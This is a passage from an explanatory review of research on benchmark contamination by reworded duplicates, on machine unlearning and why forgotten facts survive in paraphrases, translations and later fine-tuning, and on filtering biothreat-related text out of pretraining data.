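| MBPP | None | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The effect is largest on MuSR. Its makers generate each mystery from a tree of facts about the suspects, so Spiesberger and colleagues could produce new stories from the same tree. For some versions, they also replaced facts that don't affect who committed the murder. Training on these stories raised accuracy by about 20 points, as much as training on exact duplicates did.

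Accuracy rose as much on the half of the mysteries the model had never seen in any form as on the half it had seen rewritten, so the model can't simply have learned who the murderers were. It more likely learned how to work through this type of story. The choice of teacher also mattered. Accuracy reached only about 82% with solutions from a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, compared with about 86% with solutions from Claude Opus 4.5 in the same test. Training on newly invented mysteries in the same style, with no counterpart in the test, might help just as much, in which case the problem is not duplication of particular questions. The result also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a text's format strongly affects its gradient.

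Exact duplicates raised accuracy by 17 points on the half of MBPP they were copied from and by only 2 points on the other half, which is consistent with the model memorizing solutions. Semantic duplicates, with reworded tasks and alternative solutions, raised it by 9 and 7 points. The 7-point gain could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. But semantic duplicates also raised accuracy on HumanEval by 12 points, so the model seems to have become somewhat better at Python, which is hard to describe as contamination.

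Paraphrasing the ZebraLogic puzzles or shuffling their clues left both scores about where they had started, and combining all three changes lowered both by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the changes added up until the puzzles and their worked solutions no longer resembled the test. That may explain the drop, but not why paraphrasing alone had so little effect when exact duplicates raised accuracy even on the other half. Olmo 3 was also an unusual starting point because it had already trained on about half of these puzzles.

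### Close texts that are not duplicates

Semantic duplicates are usually also close to the original in an embedding, so training on any text about the same subject might produce the gains. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the non-duplicate texts closest to the benchmark questions. Accuracy on MuSR stayed between 65% and 69%, compared with 66% before fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 48.8% on MBPP and fell from 36.9% to 22.9% on ZebraLogic. They conclude that similarity of topic does not explain the gains.

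The strength of this evidence varies by benchmark. Even the texts closest to MuSR were not very similar to it (0.4 at most), and none contained a comparable mystery. For MBPP, the result is 5 points below the result for semantic duplicates. That gap is about one standard error of the difference, so a larger test might find that ordinary Python exercises help too.

The clearest result is for ZebraLogic, where most of the close neighbours were puzzles of the same type but far easier, and training on them lowered the model's score by 14 points. Training on a text can therefore make a model worse at another text with a similar embedding, as Sridharan and colleagues' gradient measurements had suggested.

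Embedding distance is still useful for finding candidates. In the Olmo 3 search, under 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of pairs above 0.8. But a developer who deletes everything above a threshold will also delete texts that didn't raise the score, and perhaps some that lowered it. Distance also doesn't measure how much a particular duplicate contributed. The reworded ZebraLogic puzzles were created as duplicates, but training on them didn't help the model on the test.

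### Training at the estimated natural rate

Fine-tuning only on duplicates exposes a model to far more of them than it would see in practice. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore estimated how common duplicates are and ran an experiment at that rate. About 40% of the MBPP matches they sampled from the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, which implies about 4 duplicates of each question per 10,000 training texts (0.4 × 0.001).

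They tested this on MuSR because Olmo 3's post-training data contained no duplicates of it, so the only duplicates would be the ones they added. They took 10,000 fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 with rewritten mysteries, four for each of 125 test questions. For comparison, they trained one model on the unaltered examples and another with exact duplicates in place of the rewritten mysteries. They repeated this with three base models, training each on the examples ten times over. The table gives the final scores.

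| Base model | Half of MuSR | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Duplicated | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| | Other | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Duplicated | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| | Other | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Duplicated | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| | Other | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

On questions with no duplicates in the data, the models trained on semantic duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher than those trained on clean data. The difference was statistically significant for all three.

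For Olmo 3, more than half of this gap comes from the clean version getting worse in the second half of training. At the halfway mark, the clean and contaminated versions scored about the same on these questions, at 57.4% and 56.5%. The clean version then fell to 51.0% while the contaminated one rose to 62.4%. The Qwen gaps don't have this cause, because the clean Qwen models improved during training. The contaminated Qwen3.5 was already 12.6 points ahead of its clean version at the halfway mark.

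A more basic reason for doubt is that the researchers took the rate from MBPP, whose beginners' exercises are very common, and applied it to MuSR, which has no known duplicates in the data. A rate based on CodeForces would have been much lower. Rewritten mysteries also made up 5% of the training examples, because the researchers duplicated 125 questions at once, and the model saw each of them ten times. The experiment shows what would happen if MuSR were as heavily duplicated as MBPP, not that any published MuSR score is 10 points too high.

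The evidence that such gains are shallow is weaker than the evidence that they exist. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show an improvement in reasoning. The contaminated Qwen3, however, improved modestly on it. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their controls are weak and recommend that developers report each benchmark alongside a related one on which the model scores well above chance.

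### What developers disclose

Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the decontamination methods that developers disclosed for nine models or model families, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. All the methods the developers named match strings, and the n-grams range from 10 to 20 tokens. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic method, and it gives no details.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes reworded test questions that survived filtering. The company removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, or that shared more than 40% of their 20-grams with one. It also removed documents with canary strings, unusual strings of characters that benchmark makers insert so that developers can find and exclude the text. Anthropic still found that rephrased questions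 from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, remained in the training data, along with official solutions and answers written by models.

Staff noticed because the model sometimes gave correct answers that did not follow from its reasoning, a clue that would not appear when the reasoning was also correct. One problem asked for a probability as a fraction in lowest terms, and then for the sum of its numerator and denominator. The model miscounted by one and got 27,903/32,768, whose numerator and denominator add up to 60,671, but it answered 237, which is correct. The correct count gives 27,904/32,768, which reduces to 109/128, and 109 + 128 is 237.

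Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 kept a section on decontamination, but its April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview put more emphasis on estimating how much contamination had affected each score. Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test on charts from scientific papers, in its training data. Staff then altered 100 questions to change the answers but keep the difficulty about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competing models scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, and Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed much.

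For SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, an automated auditor estimated the probability that a model had memorized each solution. *Benchmark Contamination*, an online summary of the card, describes the auditor as a Claude model that compares each solution with the official one. Removing the most suspicious 8% to 15% of problems narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. For MMMU-Pro, which draws on exams and textbooks, Anthropic found many of the images in its training data, saw no good way to write equivalent questions, and left out the score.

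These checks are good evidence against memorized answers, but they could miss the effect Spiesberger and colleagues measured. At the natural rate, the contaminated Qwen3.5 scored 78% on mysteries with duplicates in its training data and 75% on those without, both more than 10 points above the clean model's scores. An auditor who compared the original questions with altered ones, or suspicious questions with the rest, would find almost no difference and might conclude that the data was clean. Tests with no counterpart in the training data provide better evidence. Anthropic says Mythos Preview also improved on internal benchmarks of this kind.

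*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an indirect audit for outsiders who can't access the training data. In the normal condition, one copy of a model passes a test question as faithfully as possible to another copy, which answers it. In the noisy condition, one or more copies each delete parts of the question, reword it and add clutter, and the last copy answers from what they send. Scores on 100 multiple-choice questions were often higher in the noisy condition, and Song and colleagues suspect that the fragments triggered the model's memory of the test. But using several copies may also improve the model's reasoning, so the result is weak evidence of contamination.

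In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had no section on decontamination. It included results on newer tests, such as a set of programming tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination. Another test, ArXivMath, takes its problems from recent mathematics papers. Anthropic used the problems from June 2026, the last month the model's training data covers, and noted that it could not rule out some contamination.

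New questions prevent a model from training on the test itself or on paraphrases of it, but they protect less against the broader kind of duplicate that Spiesberger and colleagues mostly found. A new competition problem may need an algorithm that thousands of web pages already explain, and no decontamination method can remove those pages without also removing the skill the problem tests.

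## Unlearning: facts that survive in other wordings

Decontamination happens before training, but requests to delete personal data or copyrighted text often arrive after a model is in use. Retraining for every request would cost too much, so researchers have developed ways to adjust the finished model instead. All these methods start from a forget set, which contains the texts to be forgotten, each in a particular wording.

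### Raising the loss on the forget set

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, moving the parameters to raise the loss on a text. The loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent alone can ruin a model. Developers often add a term that keeps the model's other predictions in place. If F is the forget set and R is a sample of data to keep, training then minimizes

J(θ) = −(average of L(x; θ) over x in F) + λ × (average of KL(p_base ‖ p_θ) over x in R)

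The minus sign reverses the usual goal, so a higher loss on F gives a lower J. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's, and is zero if they are unchanged. The number λ sets the weight of the retained data.

Suppose F contains only the Marchetti sentence x. Without the second term, one step adds η g(x) to the parameters, which changes the loss on a paraphrase x′ by approximately

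L(x′; θ_new) − L(x′; θ) ≈ +η g(x) · g(x′)

This is the formula for learning from a paraphrase, with the sign reversed. If the two gradients have the same length and an alignment of 0.3, the paraphrase's loss rises only 0.3 times as fast as the original's. More steps would eventually suppress the paraphrase too, but would also damage everything else whose gradient points in a similar direction. If the Italian translation is in R, the second term helps preserve it.

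Another weakness is that the loss averages over all the tokens of a text. In the answer "Odile Marchetti's first workshop was in Trieste", only the last word states the fact in question. Training can greatly raise the average loss by making the opening words unlikely, while "Trieste" remains the most likely word to follow them.

Several methods try to do less damage. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of bad answers, and its penalty fades as they become less probable than in the original model. SCRUB alternates between pushing predictions on the forget set away from the original model's and pulling predictions on retained data back toward them. RMU disturbs the model's internal representations of the forget set. None of these methods guarantees that the model loses the fact. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and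 colleagues, 2026) discusses a finding that gradient ascent and NPO can move probability from the forgotten sentence to paraphrases of it.

### Rewording and translating the question

The TOFU benchmark, released in 2024, made unlearning easy to measure. Researchers fine-tune a model on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs. The early methods did poorly even on TOFU's own English questions, so it was still unclear how well a better method would work on other wordings.

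Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, edited single facts out of models such as GPT-J and then asked automatically reworded questions. The deleted answer appeared among 20 attempts 29% of the time. Including paraphrases in the editing helped only when the edits were strong enough to damage the model's other knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reported that, in tests on real celebrities, unlearning one form of a fact left equivalent forms largely intact, a problem it named "Form-Dependent Bias".

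*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest successor to TOFU so far, a benchmark covering 174 combinations of language and script and 25 types of paraphrase. The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on invented and real material, including TOFU, in one of 27 languages at a time. They then applied three unlearning methods in the same language, stopping each once it had removed about 95% of what fine-tuning had added in that language. This common stopping point makes the methods comparable, since running a method for longer makes the model forget more of everything.

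To measure what remains, they use the probability p that a model gives to the correct answer:

R = (p_unlearned − p_retrained) / (p_original − p_retrained)

R is 0 if the model has forgotten as much as one fine-tuned without the forget set, and 1 if it has forgotten nothing. The table gives the share removed, 1 − R, as a percentage. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, and GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on retained data.

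| Method | Question and answer in the unlearned language | Question in another language | Both in another language | Left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 49% |
| GradDiff | 100% | 96% | 111% | 26% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 75% |

All three methods pass the usual test, shown in the first column. But after RMU, only 18% of the other languages reached 90% removal. GradDiff's 111% is too high, because it means the model gives the right answer less often than a model that never learned the fact.

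The averages for other languages need some caution. Fine-tuning had raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in the training language, but by only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language. Unlearning therefore had little to remove in many languages, and a ratio of two small numbers is unstable.

In one example, Skow and colleagues unlearned a fact using questions in Hindi written in Roman letters. The probability of the correct answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001, but for the same question in Hindi's native script it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The language, meaning and expected answer were the same, so only the script can explain the difference. Wording mattered within English too. After unlearning, one model gave an author's name a probability of 0.827 when the request began "Tell me", and 0.621 when it was a question with the birth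 date and birthplace swapped.

The obvious remedy, unlearning in every language, did more harm in these experiments to retained facts and to the models' ability to write in several languages. Skow and colleagues instead developed a way to pick the three languages out of six that would best cover the rest. Unlearning in those three left 8% to 27% less of the facts in the other languages than unlearning in an average choice of three. In a test across all six languages, the models still gave about a quarter of the answers in full.

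Other results show that forgetting can spread across languages. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), gradient ascent in English or Japanese made the target facts almost inaccessible in every language tested, but gradient ascent in Arabic did not. Strong forgetting often came with broad damage to knowledge the model should have kept. When one model was supposed to forget facts only in Arabic, its score on this other knowledge was 0.596 in Arabic and averaged 0.030 in the other languages. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found in three model families that forgetting often spreads between closely related languages and can weaken considerably from one script to another.

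Even when forgetting spreads, the model may still hold the knowledge. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that unlearning mostly changed a model's later layers. The researchers calculated the direction of that change and shifted the model's internal activity along it, without further training or any of the forgotten data. This restored knowledge in several languages, as one would expect if unlearning had blocked the answer without removing the fact.

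### Questions that imply the answer

A user can also ask for something that follows from the forgotten fact. If a model is supposed to forget that Marchetti's workshop was in Trieste, the user can ask which country she worked in. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds such questions from Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books. One asks on which continent a man named Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. The paper's benchmark has six kinds of indirect question, each with a different logical structure.

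They report how much of a model's original accuracy each unlearning method removed, so higher figures mean more forgetting. These are the results for NPO on the direct question and three of the indirect kinds:

| Model | Direct | Chain of two facts | Ruling out alternatives | Reasoning back from a negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.4% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 51.9% |
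| Qwen3-32B | 58.9% | 65.9% | 15.9% | 41.8% |

Earlier benchmarks with indirect questions mostly used chains, which are among the easier cases for NPO. But no kind of question is always the hardest. A method called PALU removed 79% of the Llama model's accuracy on questions about ruling out alternatives, but only 21% of its accuracy on direct questions.

Some of the remaining accuracy comes from guessing rather than leakage. A question that rules out alternatives may reveal part of its answer, and a model can guess from a French-sounding name that a man was European. Qian and colleagues compare each model with the same model before unlearning, rather than with one retrained without the removed data, so they cannot separate such guesses from surviving knowledge.

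Their recovery tests avoid part of this problem because they include only answers the model had stopped giving. Rounding the parameters to fewer digits, a common way to shrink a model, brought back 86% of the direct answers that gradient ascent had removed from the Llama model. Unlearning can change the parameters so little that rounding erases the changes.

### Benign relearning

Brief retraining is another test of whether a fact is still in the parameters. In benign relearning, someone fine-tunes an unlearned model on harmless text that does not answer the forgotten questions, and the model starts answering them again. A company that adapts an unlearned model to its own documents could restore forgotten facts by accident.

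A developer who wants to keep texts with this effect out of later training needs to know which ones they are. The benchmark *BLUR* (2025) tested further training on text of high, medium and low relevance to the forgotten topic, and more relevant text seemed to bring back more of what had been forgotten. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that similar sentence structure matters more than relevance.

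Yoon and colleagues first point out that the texts in BLUR differed in length. Each model trained on its text for a fixed number of passes, so longer texts meant more updates. When they gave every text the same number of steps and recorded the best score along the way, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, even the Latin filler text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as passages about Harry.

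Their main experiment uses TOFU and a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters. The model had to forget ten authors, and the test was whether it would again give their full names when asked, for example, who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The researchers compared two sets of text for further training:

- The same-topic set asked other things about the forgotten authors, such as their genres and awards.
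- The same-structure set asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions.

Structure was measured by character-level edit similarity to the test questions, which averaged 0.45 for the same-structure set and 0.23 for the same-topic set. In one comparison, the model gave none of the forgotten names at any point during 47 steps of training on the same-topic set. On the same-structure set, it gave 20% of them after 11 steps and 80% after 23. A model that had never seen the ten authors gave none of the names after either kind of training, so the names must have survived unlearning. The pattern held for the unlearning methods gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, and for a smaller model, Phi-1.5.

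Two measurements on the unlearned model help explain this. Yoon and colleagues averaged the model's internal representations at the last token of each text, and separately averaged the gradients over each set. By both measures, the same-structure set was much closer to the forgotten questions than the same-topic set. Training on questions about strangers therefore moved the parameters in much the same direction as training on the forgotten answers would have. This fits Kim and colleagues' results on question format.

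The researchers also checked which words unlearning had suppressed. They split each answer into a template ("The full name of the author born in … is") and the name. As unlearning went on, the loss rose faster on the template than on the name. When they supplied the template, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Further training on other authors' names restores the template, and the model then produces the right name again.

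The comparison is flawed, however, because the two sets differ in direction as well as in sentence structure. The same-topic set usually has the forgotten name in the question and the facts about the author after it. The test goes from facts to a name, and the same-structure set also goes in that direction, from a birthplace to a name. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage has little influence if its phrases come in the reverse order, which could explain why the same-topic set had no effect.

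Two further checks strengthen the claim. In the first, the model had unlearned Harry Potter trivia. The same-topic set had little effect, even though it contained answers to five of the ten test questions, while similarly worded questions about Frodo and Sherlock Holmes brought the answers back. In the second, the model had unlearned part of a biochemistry review. Sentences from the review with the key terms replaced by nonsense restored its knowledge almost completely, and worked better than nonsense questions in the style of the test. But these sentences kept some of the original abbreviations, so they were not entirely off topic.

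Sentence structure thus strongly affects the results, at least for facts that a model learned or unlearned in a rigid format. It does not explain why training on "lorem ipsum" also restores unlearned facts, since that text shares no meaningful structure with trivia questions. This result suggests that almost any further training can undo some kinds of unlearning.

### Paraphrasing the forget set

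If unlearning suppresses the question template because every question shares it, varying the questions should make it suppress the name instead. In a method they call syntactic diversification, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in different structures, discarded versions that changed the meaning or were too similar, and ran gradient ascent on the resulting questions. For example, "What is the full name of the geology author born in Karachi" became a sentence about a writer born there "back on June 30, 1975", followed by a request for the name.

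After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, further training on the same-structure set brought back no names. Supplying the template no longer brought them back either. The names also disappeared in fewer steps, which left less time for damage to other knowledge. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, on knowledge the model should keep.

| Knowledge tested | Original questions | Varied questions |
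|---|---|---|
| Real authors | 0.401 | 0.485 |
| World facts | 0.606 | 0.610 |
| Fictitious authors to keep | 0.161 | 0.313 |

Varying the questions does little measured harm. Two of the three components of the world-facts score fell, each by less than 0.01. Someone has to generate and check the paraphrases, but Llama-3-8B, a small open model, wrote them nearly as well as GPT-4o. Unlearning itself still does severe damage, though. Even with varied questions, the model assigned an average probability of only 0.06 to correct answers about the authors it was supposed to remember.

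The test also rather favoured the remedy. Yoon and colleagues tried to bring the names back with text that resembled the original questions, but the varied forget set no longer resembled them. They did not try translations or text as varied as the new forget set. Patil and colleagues had found that paraphrases gave little protection against reworded questions, although they used a different method and allowed 20 attempts at each answer. Varying the forget set takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but it has not yet passed the tests that other methods fail.

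A stricter approach is to choose an unlearning method by its worst result across many forms of question. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) does this with direct, indirect and reversed questions. It reports that facts removed by its method, JensUn++, did not return when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model later unlearned other datasets.

### The text a fact came from

How easily a model forgets a fact also depends on how the model learned it. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models on the same invented facts, presented in different ways. They then made the models unlearn some of the facts, using wordings that had not appeared in training, and scored the trade-off between forgetting those facts and keeping the rest. A score of 0.5 means a method removes both sets of facts at the same rate, which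 is no better than damaging the model at random.

Facts the model had learned from three paraphrases were harder to remove than facts learned from one sentence. Removal was easier when only the facts to keep had been paraphrased. When every fact had three paraphrases, the trade-off between removing some facts and keeping others was better than when every fact had one version. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more orderly way, so that unlearning can separate them. Widespread rewriting of training data therefore need not make unlearning harder overall, but a fact with many more versions than its neighbours will be hard to remove.

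The surrounding text mattered even more. When a fact came from a paragraph that also contained facts the model was meant to keep, the score was close to 0.5 in nearly every test, compared with about 0.6 or higher for facts taught separately. If a model learned about Marchetti from a short biography, and she wanted it to forget her home address but not her prizes, it would probably forget both at about the same rate. The researchers think the model ties all the facts in such a paragraph to the person's name.

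Forgetting whole paragraphs worked better, and so did forgetting single facts if each had its own sentence in the paragraph. Developers can rarely arrange web text to suit future removal requests, but they could arrange customer records that way. All these models learned the facts in fine-tuning, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with facts learned in pretraining.

### Ripple effects on other people's data

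Even when a developer retrains without the deleted data, the new model can reveal other data that the old one did not. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each one once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on it. They gave the model 25,000 prompts, collected every address it produced, deleted those addresses from the data, and fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again on the rest. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first had not. It took four rounds before the same prompts produced no addresses.

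Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect. To rule out chance, the researchers also retrained five times without deleting anything, and these models revealed fewer new addresses. The first model had already given fairly high probabilities to the addresses that surfaced later. In these tests the model always chose its most likely next token, so a deleted address may have been appearing in place of the second most likely one.

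Adding training data can also expose people. Some addresses that a model did not output soon after training on them appeared later, once it had trained on similar ones. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such cases. When they removed the later text that overlapped with the names in these addresses and repeated that stretch of training, the model output only 10 of them. Part of this drop may have occurred because any change to the data can affect which addresses appear. In a smaller test with four addresses, the model output them in only 36% of trials after training on entirely new text. But the overlap clearly matters, and it can be as short as a shared first name, which is far too short for any deduplication program to match.

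A deletion request concerns one person, so a developer who checks only whether that person's address is gone would miss the risk the model poses to everyone else in the data.

### What should unlearning guarantee?

TOFU's facts occur nowhere else, so if an answer survives in another wording, unlearning has failed by every standard. With real data, even a model retrained without the deleted text can still reproduce a fact it learned from other documents, and it can also still complete deleted passages.

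Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have used "unlearning" for two different goals. They call the first "untraining", which removes the influence of the listed examples S and is the usual retraining standard. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour of which S is only a sample. The resulting model should match one trained without S_full, the set of all examples of that concept in the training data. If S is the original Marchetti sentence and S_full also includes the fuzzy copy, the paraphrase and the translation, only unlearning in this sense requires the model to forget Trieste.

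Critics of the retraining standard can point out that when a document has hardly affected a model, perhaps because many others say the same thing, the correct way to untrain it is to leave the model as it is. If someone asks a company to delete a page with their home address, the company could meet this standard perfectly while the model still gives the address. Some researchers therefore aim for "deep unlearning", which Qian and colleagues describe as also preventing a model from deducing the target fact from facts it keeps.

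The reply is that a right to withdraw data is different from a right to stop a model from stating what the data said. Triantafillou and colleagues class deleting a user's data on request as untraining, and removing dangerous knowledge as unlearning. If a novelist withdraws a book, reviewers who described its plot have not withdrawn their reviews, and the model may go on using what it learned from them. Suppressing the plot would also block what the model learned from the reviews. It could still leave the book's influence in place, since a model can stop giving an answer without becoming like one retrained without the book. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that information about the forget set may remain recoverable from a model's internal representations after its outputs no longer show it.

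This reply is persuasive for the novelist but less so for the home address. European law defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, whatever document it is in, so a paraphrase of the address is personal data just as much as the page the person found. Whether the law requires its removal from a trained model is unsettled, but S_full is the better target for such requests because a list of documents is a poor guide to what the person wants removed.

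Developers who choose that target still need a way to reach it. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be unable to list every example of a concept. A complete list would have to include the paraphrases and translations that string matching misses. The researchers add that some capabilities arise from so many kinds of data that no natural S_full exists.

Even untraining can be impossible for a method that has access only to the model and the list of examples to delete. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show that different datasets can produce the same model but require very different results once the same examples are deleted. For example, one dataset might contain the Marchetti sentence and its translation, and another only the sentence, yet both might produce identical models. After the sentence is deleted, the first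 model should still place her workshop in Trieste, but the second should not. Without access to the data, a method cannot distinguish the two cases. Radić and colleagues conclude that a model designed for this kind of deletion may have to retain more information about its training data than an ordinary model does.

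## Filtering out hazardous knowledge by topic

A developer who wants to withhold dangerous knowledge has no list of documents to delete, whereas a benchmark has a fixed set of questions and a deletion request names a person or page. Material that could help someone make a biological weapon appears in papers, textbooks, lecture notes and forum posts that nobody has catalogued. Even a perfect search for copies and paraphrases of the known papers would miss a textbook with an independent explanation of the same technique. Developers therefore filter by topic instead of by textual similarity, and remove everything on the dangerous subject before pretraining.

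Filtering by topic makes paraphrases much less of a problem. Suppose glassblowing were the dangerous subject. A filter for text about glass would remove the original Marchetti sentence, the fuzzy copy, the paraphrase and, if it covered Italian, the translation. It would also remove a museum guide to Venetian goblets that doesn't explain how to blow glass. It would keep both Café Lenz sentences, since neither mentions glass. A topic filter therefore deletes harmless text on the subject and misses revealing text that seems to be about something else.

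### A blocklist and a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested topic filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with or without text on biology that could be relevant to biological threats. Their full filter has two steps:

1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms. A language model had extracted these from 15,231 relevant papers, and the researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data.
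2. A classifier checks the rest. It is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text, and it rejects a document if any part scores above a threshold.

The "strong" filter deletes every document that contains at least two blocklist terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% from a final phase of 50 billion tokens, which was richer in scientific text. The "weak" filter also uses the blocklist alone in the main phase but adds the classifier in the final one, where it removed 4.96%. Using both the blocklist and the classifier throughout would add 0.83% to the computation needed for training, about half of it for generating synthetic documents.

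A blocklist matches strings, but it can catch reworded text because a rewrite can change every sentence and still need the same technical terms. To prepare the classifier for different kinds of writing, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the papers as lectures, exams and articles. These rewrites made up three-quarters of the relevant documents in one of their test sets, and the blocklist still found 98% of all the relevant documents in that set.

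The 98% probably overstates the share of relevant web pages that the blocklist catches, because the test papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied its terms. A second test set included ordinary web pages, but only ones the blocklist had already flagged, so this test could not reveal relevant pages the blocklist had missed. The corpus was also in English, and a list of English terms would catch a translated paper only where the terms are the same in both languages.

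In the second test set, 44% of the flagged documents were relevant. This share, called precision, is likely to be much lower on the web as a whole. With the classifier's threshold set at 0.5 instead of the usual 0.0105, the two steps together removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main phase, about a ninth of what the blocklist removed alone.

### What the filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about what they call proxy knowledge, which is biology that is fairly harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model never sees the options together, and its answer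 is the option it gives the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% in both versions.

| Filter | Proxy knowledge, options shown | Proxy knowledge, options hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both steps throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but they kept 50% to 58% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the options were shown. Some of this remaining advantage may come from ruling out implausible answers, and some may come from knowledge of general biology or from documents that the filter missed.

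The strong filter removed nearly twice as many documents from the final phase as the weak one, but it did not clearly reduce proxy knowledge more. The two models' scores differ by about 1 to 2 points, and each score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. Most of the extra documents probably taught the model little about the subject. The weak filter's lead in general ability comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. On the other three tests, the averages for the unfiltered, strong and weak models are within a point of each other.

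O'Brien and colleagues tried to go beyond filtering by having a language model rewrite the relevant papers with false information and adding the results to the final phase of training. They hoped this would confuse the model being trained about the subject, but it often raised that model's test score. They suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the model exploit patterns in the questions. If so, text that slips through a filter could also raise a test score without teaching the model anything dangerous.

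The filtered models withstood further training on the subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. But they could still use information in the prompt, and they answered well when the researchers supplied a paper's abstract along with a question about it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find such a text for the model could read it themselves. That is a fair point about abstracts, but a capable model could also explain the text and help apply it.

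### Passages inside other documents

A filter that classifies whole documents will keep a news article with only one paragraph on the dangerous subject. Models can learn a surprising amount from such fragments. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 could produce some basic French, though it was trained on English documents with only occasional French quotations.

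Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They could not train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. A small classifier used the text on both sides of each token to estimate how likely it was to be medical, since a word such as "virus" can also appear in an article on computer security. The researchers then either excluded the flagged tokens from the loss, so that the model received them as input but did not learn to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

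The effect of filtering can be measured as a compute slowdown. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30 for the largest model tested, which had 1.8 billion parameters, and replacing individual tokens gave one of more than 7,000.

The document classifier had a higher F1 score (which combines precision and recall) than the token classifier, 0.94 compared with 0.89, each on its own task. The difference in slowdown therefore probably comes less from classification errors than from medical passages inside documents that the document classifier correctly judged to be mostly about something else.

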